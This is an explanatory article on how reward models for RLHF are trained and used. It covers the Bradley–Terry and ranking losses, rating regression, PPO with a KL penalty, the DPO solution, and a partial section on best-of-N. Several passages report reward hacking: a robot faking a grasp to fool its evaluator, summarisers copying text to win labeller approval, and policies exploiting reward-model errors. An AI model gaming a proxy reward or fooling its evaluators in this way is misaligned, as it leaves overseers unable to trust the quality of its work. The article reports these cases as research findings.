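# Reward models that predict human judgments of text: how they are trained, used and trusted in summarisation and instruction following

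## What is a reward model, and why was one needed?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that predicts how much people would favour the response. To build one, developers ask people to judge a sample of machine-written text, usually by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The network learns from those judgments and can then score text that nobody has read. Developers use the scores mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

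Two OpenAI studies set the pattern for using reward models on text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Both teams began with the complaint that the standard ways of training a language model do not optimise for text that people find good.

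### Imitating text and writing good text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It produces a whole response by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text (web pages, books and Wikipedia in the 2020 study) to assign a higher probability to each token that actually came next. This makes the model good at continuing documents, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a page that opens with one exam question often continues with a second, so a model with only this training may well respond to a question with another question.

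The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write examples of the desired behaviour, and the next-token training continues on those examples alone. For an example of T tokens that a person wrote in response to a prompt x, the procedure minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where p is the model's probability for the token that the person wrote at position t. This helps a great deal, and RLHF normally starts from a model that has already gone through it. Its weakness is that the formula has no term for how much a mistake matters. Stiennon and colleagues note that it makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

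Suppose the human summary of a news story ends with the words "stuck in China because of bad weather". One model gives every word a probability of 1 except the country, where it gives "China" 0.6 and "Japan" 0.4. Another gives every word a probability of 1 except the adjective, where it gives "bad" 0.6 and "poor" 0.4. Both models have a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, even though the first will write the wrong country four times in ten and the second will never write anything false.

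Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. First, imitation pushes the model to give some probability to every example in the data, including the bad ones, and the summaries that Reddit users hastily add to their own posts are often bad. Second, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything it was trained on.

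Better examples would presumably ease some of this, but it is unclear how much. The natural control would have been to spend the same amount of labellers' time (labellers are the people paid to judge or write text) on high-quality demonstrations and train on those. The 2020 study did not include this control because the researchers judged it too expensive.

### A score instead of an example

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, instead of giving it examples to copy. The score is called the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Turning it on when the room is cold brings more reward than turning it on when the room is warm, and over many rounds training makes the better-rewarded choices more likely.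 The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation.

A language model is already such a rule. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and a single reward arrives when the response is complete. The model can therefore serve directly as the policy, though it starts out fluent, whereas the thermostat started out random. Training also uses text that the model itself produces. If summaries containing "Japan" score badly, the probability of "Japan" falls, and if "poor weather" scores as well as "bad weather", training doesn't favour either adjective.

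All of this requires a score. The software calculates one in a video game, but summaries have no built-in score, so for years researchers used a formula to produce one.

The most widely used formula was ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced as a way to evaluate summarisation systems. It counts the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary by a person. A mistake that Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, found in the output of a summariser shows what can go wrong. A news article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, after his opponent Mayweather turned up almost two hours late for a workout. The summariser put the promise in the wrong mouth. Suppose the reference summary had been "Pacquiao has promised to be on time for the fight", and compare two candidates:

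- "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight" shares nine of the reference's ten words and eight of its nine word pairs.
- "Pacquiao says he will arrive punctually" shares one word and no pairs.

The false sentence wins by a wide margin over the true one.

Lin designed ROUGE to compare whole summarisation systems, and it ranks them fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each individual summary, and ROUGE is poor at providing one. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that only about 40% of the summaries ROUGE scored as good were good by those ratings. A policy trained to maximise ROUGE is therefore optimising something only loosely related to quality.

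### Why not just ask people?

People could give better scores, but training needs too many of them. Each of the main training runs of Stiennon and colleagues used one million episodes, and in each episode the model summarised one post and received a reward. Their labellers took thousands of hours to make 64,832 comparisons. At that pace, judging every episode in one run would have taken about fifteen times as long, and each new run or changed setting would have needed a new set of judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

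A reward model scores outputs so that people don't have to judge every one. People judge tens of thousands of responses, a network learns to predict their judgments, and the network then scores a million outputs. For text, the network is normally a language model with a new output layer that produces the score, so it does not have to learn English from the judgments.

The drawback of a reward model is that its score is only a prediction of human judgment. The network has learned from a small sample of judgments on a narrow range of text, and OpenAI, writing about its summarisation work, described it as "only a proxy for human preferences". Experiments are needed to find out whether this proxy is better than ROUGE and how much a model can be trained against it before its scores become misleading.

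### From robots to summaries

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, not to work with language. A contractor watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against the model's current predictions. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because they found that people gave comparisons much more consistently.

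With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as systems with access to the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games, but in Qbert it never got past the first level on human feedback. In all these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

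In a more telling demonstration, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip. A good summary, much like a backflip, is easy to recognise but hard to specify.

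The 2017 experiments also had two failures that recur in the work on text. The first occurred when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the task, and in Pong the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The second was an error in human judgment. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator.

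Böhm and colleagues applied the idea to news summaries. They used existing ratings of five summaries for each of 500 articles, with five crowd workers rating each summary, and trained a network to predict the ratings from the article and summary alone, without a reference summary. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE. They then trained a summariser on the learned reward instead of ROUGE, its usual reward. Its ROUGE scores fell, but three human readers preferred its summaries, rating them higher on 75% of documents and the ROUGE version's higher on 15%. The test covered only 20 documents, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the correlations.

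Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a much larger network, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and collected their own judgments. Labellers saw four outputs and picked the best. On simple matters of style this worked very well. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations of passages from books to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was a cheerful tone, and 86% when it was vivid description. (One run went memorably wrong. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept, and since labellers had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else.)

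The results for summarisation were different. After training with 60,000 labels and two million episodes, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. For both kinds of text, they liked the summaries from a trivial method, which copies the first three sentences, even more than the trained model's.

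Copying has an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets. They found 26 and 29 of the copied summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 from a model with supervised fine-tuning only. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying. This does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to a person's own summary, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many were mainly checking for copying because it is quick to do. For news, the labellers' preference may have been reasonable, because Stiennon and colleagues later found that the reference summaries in the same news collection often left out a key fact or added one that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, however, Stiennon and colleagues' more closely supervised labellers rated simple copying poorly, which supports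 the suspicion that the earlier labellers were mainly checking for copying.

Direct measurements also showed that labellers agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with each other. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two of the researchers chose the same one 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller did so 38% of the time according to the appendix, or 46% according to the main text, where chance would give 25%. So the reward model probably predicted the labellers' choices as intended, but those choices did not reflect what the researchers meant by a good summary, and a policy trained on the score had the same mismatch.

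### The three steps

Ziegler and colleagues had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, which made it hard to catch careless work in time. They recommended working in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so, with much closer contact between researchers and labellers. Their procedure starts from a model with supervised fine-tuning and has three steps:

1. Collect judgments. For each post, draw summaries from several sources, among them the current policy, the starting policy and the Reddit user's own summary. Show labellers two at a time and record which they prefer.
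2. Fit the reward model. Train a network on these comparisons so that the preferred summary tends to get the higher score.
3. Optimise the policy. Let the language model write summaries, score each one with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

The cycle can then repeat, with labellers judging summaries from the improved policy. The 2020 team did not follow this cycle very strictly, and changed its data collection and training methods along the way.

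Ouyang and colleagues number the steps differently. Their first step is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, the second is collecting comparisons and training the reward model, and the third is PPO. The procedure is otherwise nearly the same. Later recipes are longer, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. Reward models are now often used alongside automatic checks, for instance of whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

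## How do human comparisons become a numeric score?

A reward model starts out as a language model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. At every token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Its last layer turns this list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the last layer and put in one with a single output:

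$$r_\theta(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. Developers normally take the hidden state at the end of the response (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook), because a language model works from left to right and only the final position can draw on the whole text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls reward models of this kind discriminative, in contrast to generative ones, which give their judgment as text.

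In the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main models, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the new layer adds only about 4,000 weights to a network of 6.7 billion. These weights start at random values, which makes the first scores meaningless, and training then adjusts the whole network. The team trained each reward model between 3 and 10 times with different random seeds and kept the best one, because both the starting weights and the order of the data affected accuracy.

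The choice of starting language model seems to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues built their final reward model on a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly question answering. They did so "for historical reasons" and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from a model fine-tuned on their labellers' demonstrations.

### From comparisons to a loss

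No labeller ever writes down the number that the network should output. The data consist only of records that somebody preferred one response to another, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which people also use to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each item i a positive strength p and assumes that

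$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

A team with strength 3 therefore beats a team with strength 1 three times in four. A network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the next step is to write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential then gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

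where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, and that difference is the logarithm of the odds that the first item wins.

Training looks for the θ that makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

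$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and the average is over all comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of the same post scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first summary with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the labeller prefers the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31.

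| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Whichever summary the labeller chooses, the training step pushes its score up and the other's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the other summary being chosen. This is 0.27 if the labeller agreed with the model and 0.73 if not, so an unexpected label changes the network more than an expected one.

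The loss also discourages overconfidence. If 73% of labellers would choose the first summary, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. The loss is lowest when the gap predicts the actual split, so a gap can be read as how likely people are to prefer one summary over the other. Stiennon and colleagues found that the Reddit users' summaries they had filtered out of their dataset scored on average more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept, which they interpreted as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred.

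The Bradley–Terry model treats a labeller's choice as partly random, even though it assigns each response a fixed quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this model. Every response has a single true value, each labeller perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the labeller picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the labeller's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The single true value is a substantial assumption, while the shape of the curve is largely a matter of convenience.

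Reward models also have far less data per item than a sports league. Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, which averages over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a reward model's training data often appears in just one comparison. If every response had its own independent score, the best fit would push the scores of the winner and loser in each pair infinitely far apart, and those scores would carry no information about any other text. The method works because one network computes all the scores from the text, so each comparison also shifts the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the true reward and the network, the fitted scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, except for an unknown constant.

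### The missing zero point

That constant is unknown because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would move the two summaries from 1.5 and 0.5 to 101.5 and 100.5, but the gap would still be 1 and every prediction would stay the same. Doubling the scores would widen the gap to 2 and raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so comparisons do determine the distances between scores.

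After training, both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that human-written text averaged 0. Stiennon and colleagues used the Reddit users' own summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used their labellers' demonstrations. A response with a positive score therefore scored higher than the average human-written one.

Even after this single shift, scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also cancel out. The network could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about law without changing the loss. A high score is therefore good evidence that a response is better than others to the same prompt, but much weaker evidence that it is good.

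For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA ran their best reward model on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale, and the mathematics allows it. Sun and colleagues found in simulations that such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality. But their simulated labeller was another reward model, which can score any response. A person may find it much harder to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

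### Learning from rankings

Labellers spend most of each comparison reading, so Ouyang and colleagues showed them between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. Labellers could mark responses of similar quality as tied, and the researchers excluded tied pairs from training.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, as if they were separate comparisons. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it matched the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass can update the network on the same text eight times. Even with the final method, going through the data more than once quickly made predictions worse on comparisons the researchers had held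 back. A single pass is now the usual practice, according to Lambert.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element and average their losses:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The network scores each of the nine responses once, uses those scores for all 36 pairs, and is then updated once. This eliminated the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-back comparisons. Training also took less computation, because the network no longer reprocessed a response for every pair it appeared in. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the update. Each training batch contained 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

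Averaging also makes sense because the 36 pairs are not independent judgments. A labeller who puts A above B and B above C has not separately compared A with C. The Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert describes as an alternative, treats the ranking as a series of choices instead of splitting it into pairs. The labeller first picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top one is picked first with probability 0.67 and the middle one is then picked over the last with probability 0.73, so the whole order has a probability of 0.49. For two responses, the formula is identical to Bradley–Terry.

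### Ratings instead of comparisons

A more direct approach is to ask people for a score. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, annotators rate each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model then learns by regression, which minimises the squared difference between its output and the rating. If the rating is 4 and the model outputs 3.2, the loss is 0.8², or 0.64.

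Researchers had found it hard to tell whether training on ratings or on comparisons was better, because the available datasets had only one or the other and differed in many other ways. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated the two responses separately, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After cleaning, 7,118 comparisons remained. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each method and measured how often the resulting models picked the better response on RewardBench.

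| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, using only which response won | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with the loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Plain Bradley–Terry scored lowest, but most of the gap closed once the loss accounted for how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it. That seems reasonable, though the smaller gaps are weak evidence. They selected the saved version of each model that scored best on this same benchmark, and a difference of 0.3 points on 2,985 items could easily be chance.

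The combined method probably did best because each kind of label leaves something out. Ratings are too coarse to capture some preferences, and annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Comparisons don't record absolute quality, so two excellent responses can produce the same record as two poor ones. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use them to discard every response below a fixed standard. A Bradley–Terry score can only help a developer choose among responses to the same prompt.

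Training only on which response won also discards how strongly labellers preferred it. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Ouyang and colleagues had them rate every response from 1 to 7 before ranking, but the losses of both reward models depend only on which response won. The gap between two scores then reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, which can differ greatly from how much better it is. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will choose the one without it, and the fitted gap will be large. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous error that most labellers miss, the gap will be close to zero.

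Developers have tried to restore information about how strongly annotators preferred a response. For its Llama 2 models, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strongly preferred response needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling up. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding the margin to plain Bradley–Terry gave no overall improvement. They suggest this is because the margin can penalise a correct ordering as if it were wrong. For example, if annotators call a response much better (m = 3) and the network already scores it 1 point higher, the margin version gives a loss of 2.13, while multiplying the ordinary loss by 3 gives 0.94.

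### What one number leaves out

If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, even if people prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that human preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, a labeller comparing three answers, each somewhat longer and more detailed than the one before, may prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, because the extra detail is welcome and the extra length hardly noticeable. But the difference in length between the first and third is obvious, so the labeller may prefer the first. Pooling the preferences of people with different tastes can also produce cycles, even if each person is consistent.

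*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a set of preferences perfectly. They can if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. Under Bradley–Terry the sum must be zero, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. If each of the three preferences in the example holds 75% of the time, each has log odds of ln 3, and the sum is about 3.3. The best a reward model can then do is give all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split where people lean three to one. The training procedure doesn't flag this problem, since it produces scores either way.

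It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) lists experiments that found cycles in people's choices, starting with work by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, but also notes a long debate about how common they are. Developers also use language models as labellers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on moral dilemmas about whom to sacrifice and found inconsistencies that random variation between answers could not explain. In one example, the model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

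A model can represent cyclic preferences if it gives each response several numbers instead of one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) assigns each response a vector and calculates a preference score from each pair of vectors. In the simplest version, responses with vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) get a score of a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which changes sign when the two swap places. Three responses spaced evenly around a unit circle then form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors, in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. The researchers tested the method on data they had built to contain cycles, so the results show that it can capture cycles, but not that ordinary comparisons require it. The vectors also give a policy no single quantity to maximise, so *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

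A comparison label also does not record which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, the label fits a reward for accuracy just as well as a reward for length. Many comparisons may separate the two explanations, but only if the data contain enough accurate short answers and inaccurate long ones.

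It is easier to collect annotators' reasons for their choices than to use them. Wang and colleagues had annotators justify each choice in writing, typically in about four sentences. A language model sorted the justifications by topic, with 77.5% classed as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% length, so many choices had more than one reason. The researchers then trained models to write a justification followed by a verdict. These scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained to give only the verdict, and both did worse than every model with a numeric output. The justifications may not have helped because they covered only about 6,600 tasks and followed no fixed form.

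### Is the Bradley–Terry model necessary?

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models do not need to be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because they only have to put responses in the right order. If a developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choice. The Bradley–Terry loss aims for accurate preference probabilities, which this task does not require.

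Their alternative splits each comparison into two examples, one response labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and response, and the log odds of winning serve as the score. The researchers compared this method with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs. They used an existing reward model to simulate the labeller and added errors to between 5% and 38% of its choices. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and scored that response with the simulated labeller. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when more were. Labellers in both OpenAI studies agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, which suggests that human labels fall in the noisier range.

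The result has limits. The simulated labeller's choices came from a fixed score plus random error, so its preferences contained no real cycles, and the new reward models were small and took hidden states from an unchanged language model as input. The theoretical argument also applies more clearly to picking the best of several responses than to the reinforcement learning that both OpenAI teams used. Those teams rewarded their policies with the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every score gap would keep the responses in the same order but halve the penalty's weight relative to the score.

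## How is the score used to train a language model?

Both OpenAI teams started this stage with two copies of a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. One copy stays frozen and serves as a reference. The other is the policy, which training changes by repeating the same cycle:

1. Draw a prompt from a stored collection.
2. Let the policy write a response.
3. Run the reward model on the prompt and the finished response to get a single score.
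4. Subtract a penalty if the policy is more likely than the frozen copy to write that response.
5. After a batch of several hundred responses, use PPO to make the ones with high totals more likely.

The prompts don't need human-written answers, so Stiennon and colleagues could use 287,790 Reddit posts, more than twice as many as in their filtered set of posts with usable summaries.

### The objective

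In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes, and π_ref is the frozen copy. The first term is the reward model's score. The logarithm in the second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence between the policy and the frozen copy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

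The number β sets how many points are subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, so if training had made the policy 100 times more likely to write a summary, that summary lost 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and, for their final models, added a term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from always writing the same kind of response and to keep its responses similar to the text that the reward model learned from. The penalty applies whether the policy moves towards better writing or towards the reward model's mistakes, so a rising score does not guarantee rising quality.

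### From one score to many tokens

The policy picks each token by a random draw, so the score cannot be differentiated directly with respect to the network's weights. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of the tokens drawn if the result was better than expected and lowers it if the result was worse. The difference between the result and the expectation is called the advantage.

Another network, the value function, provides the expectation by predicting the total reward still to come from the prompt and the response so far. A summary that scores 1 is better than expected if the policy usually scores 0 on that post, but worse than expected if it usually scores 2.

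The value function also spreads the single score over the tokens. Suppose the policy is summarising the news story about travellers stuck in China. After "stuck in", the value function predicts a final score of 1.0. The policy then writes "Japan", and the prediction drops to 0.2. That drop of 0.8 counts against "Japan", even though the reward model never scored the word separately. The full calculation is

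$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where V_t is the prediction just before token t, A_t is the advantage of that token, and R_t is the reward that arrives with it. For most tokens, R_t is only that token's share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

With λ = 0, each token would get credit only for the immediate change in the prediction, which is misleading if the predictions are wrong. With λ = 1, each token would get credit for everything that happened afterwards, so an early word would share the penalty for "Japan". Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, which gives a change ten tokens later about 60% of full weight.

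Both teams started the value function from the reward model's weights. The value function has to predict the reward model's score, and a copy of the reward model already responds to the features that determine it. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), this also improves the first updates to the policy. The copy still needs a lot of training, because a reward model is trained to give a meaningful output only at the end of a text. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's output was −4.87 after the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end.

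Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with two separate networks and found that the separate ones reached a higher reward, since early updates to a shared network can damage the policy's language ability. Separate networks need more memory, because a run then involves four networks: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the value function. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study, training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Ouyang and colleagues saved computation by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value function even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. Reward models of the larger size had also been unstable in training, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the value function.

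PPO's own contribution is a limit on how much one batch of responses can change the policy. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and the clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If the policy gave "China" a probability of 0.10 and the word had a positive advantage, pushing its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. The limit matters because developers update the policy several times on the same responses, and Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times. It starts afresh with every new batch, though, and their larger model went through about 3,900 batches. Only the KL penalty ties the policy to the model it started from.

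### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what training would produce if it worked perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. For a single prompt, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of this distribution:

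$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no effect on the first part. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π\*. Perfect training would therefore multiply each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

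Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes Z(x) but not π\*, so it doesn't matter here that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point.

If response A scores higher than response B, the odds of A over B grow exponentially with the gap between their scores: the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β).

| Score gap | Predicted share of people who prefer A | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.05 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.02 |
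|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 22,000 | 72 billion |
| 1 | 73% | 485 million | 5 × 10²¹ |

If two responses started out equally likely, the ideal policy at β = 1 produces them in the same proportions in which people choose them. At β = 0.05, it produces the better response about seven times as often as the other when people only slightly prefer it (a score difference of 0.1), and almost always when 73% of people prefer it. Scoring errors are amplified in the same way, so if the reward model overrates a summary by 0.1, the ideal policy writes it about seven times too often relative to the alternatives.

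Real training runs stop well short of this solution. The policy learns only from responses it writes, so a high-scoring response that the starting model would produce once in a trillion attempts will probably never appear in a million episodes, unless training first makes the policy more likely to write it. Developers also end training after a fixed number of episodes. The calculation is better read as a measure of how strongly the objective favours small differences in score than as a forecast of what a trained model will write.

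### Best-of-N

A reward model can also improve responses without training the policy. In best-of-N, the starting model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so there is no β to choose. But every answer takes N times as much computation to generate, whereas PPO's computation happens mostly during training.

The standard formula for how far best-of-N moves from the starting model is

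$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

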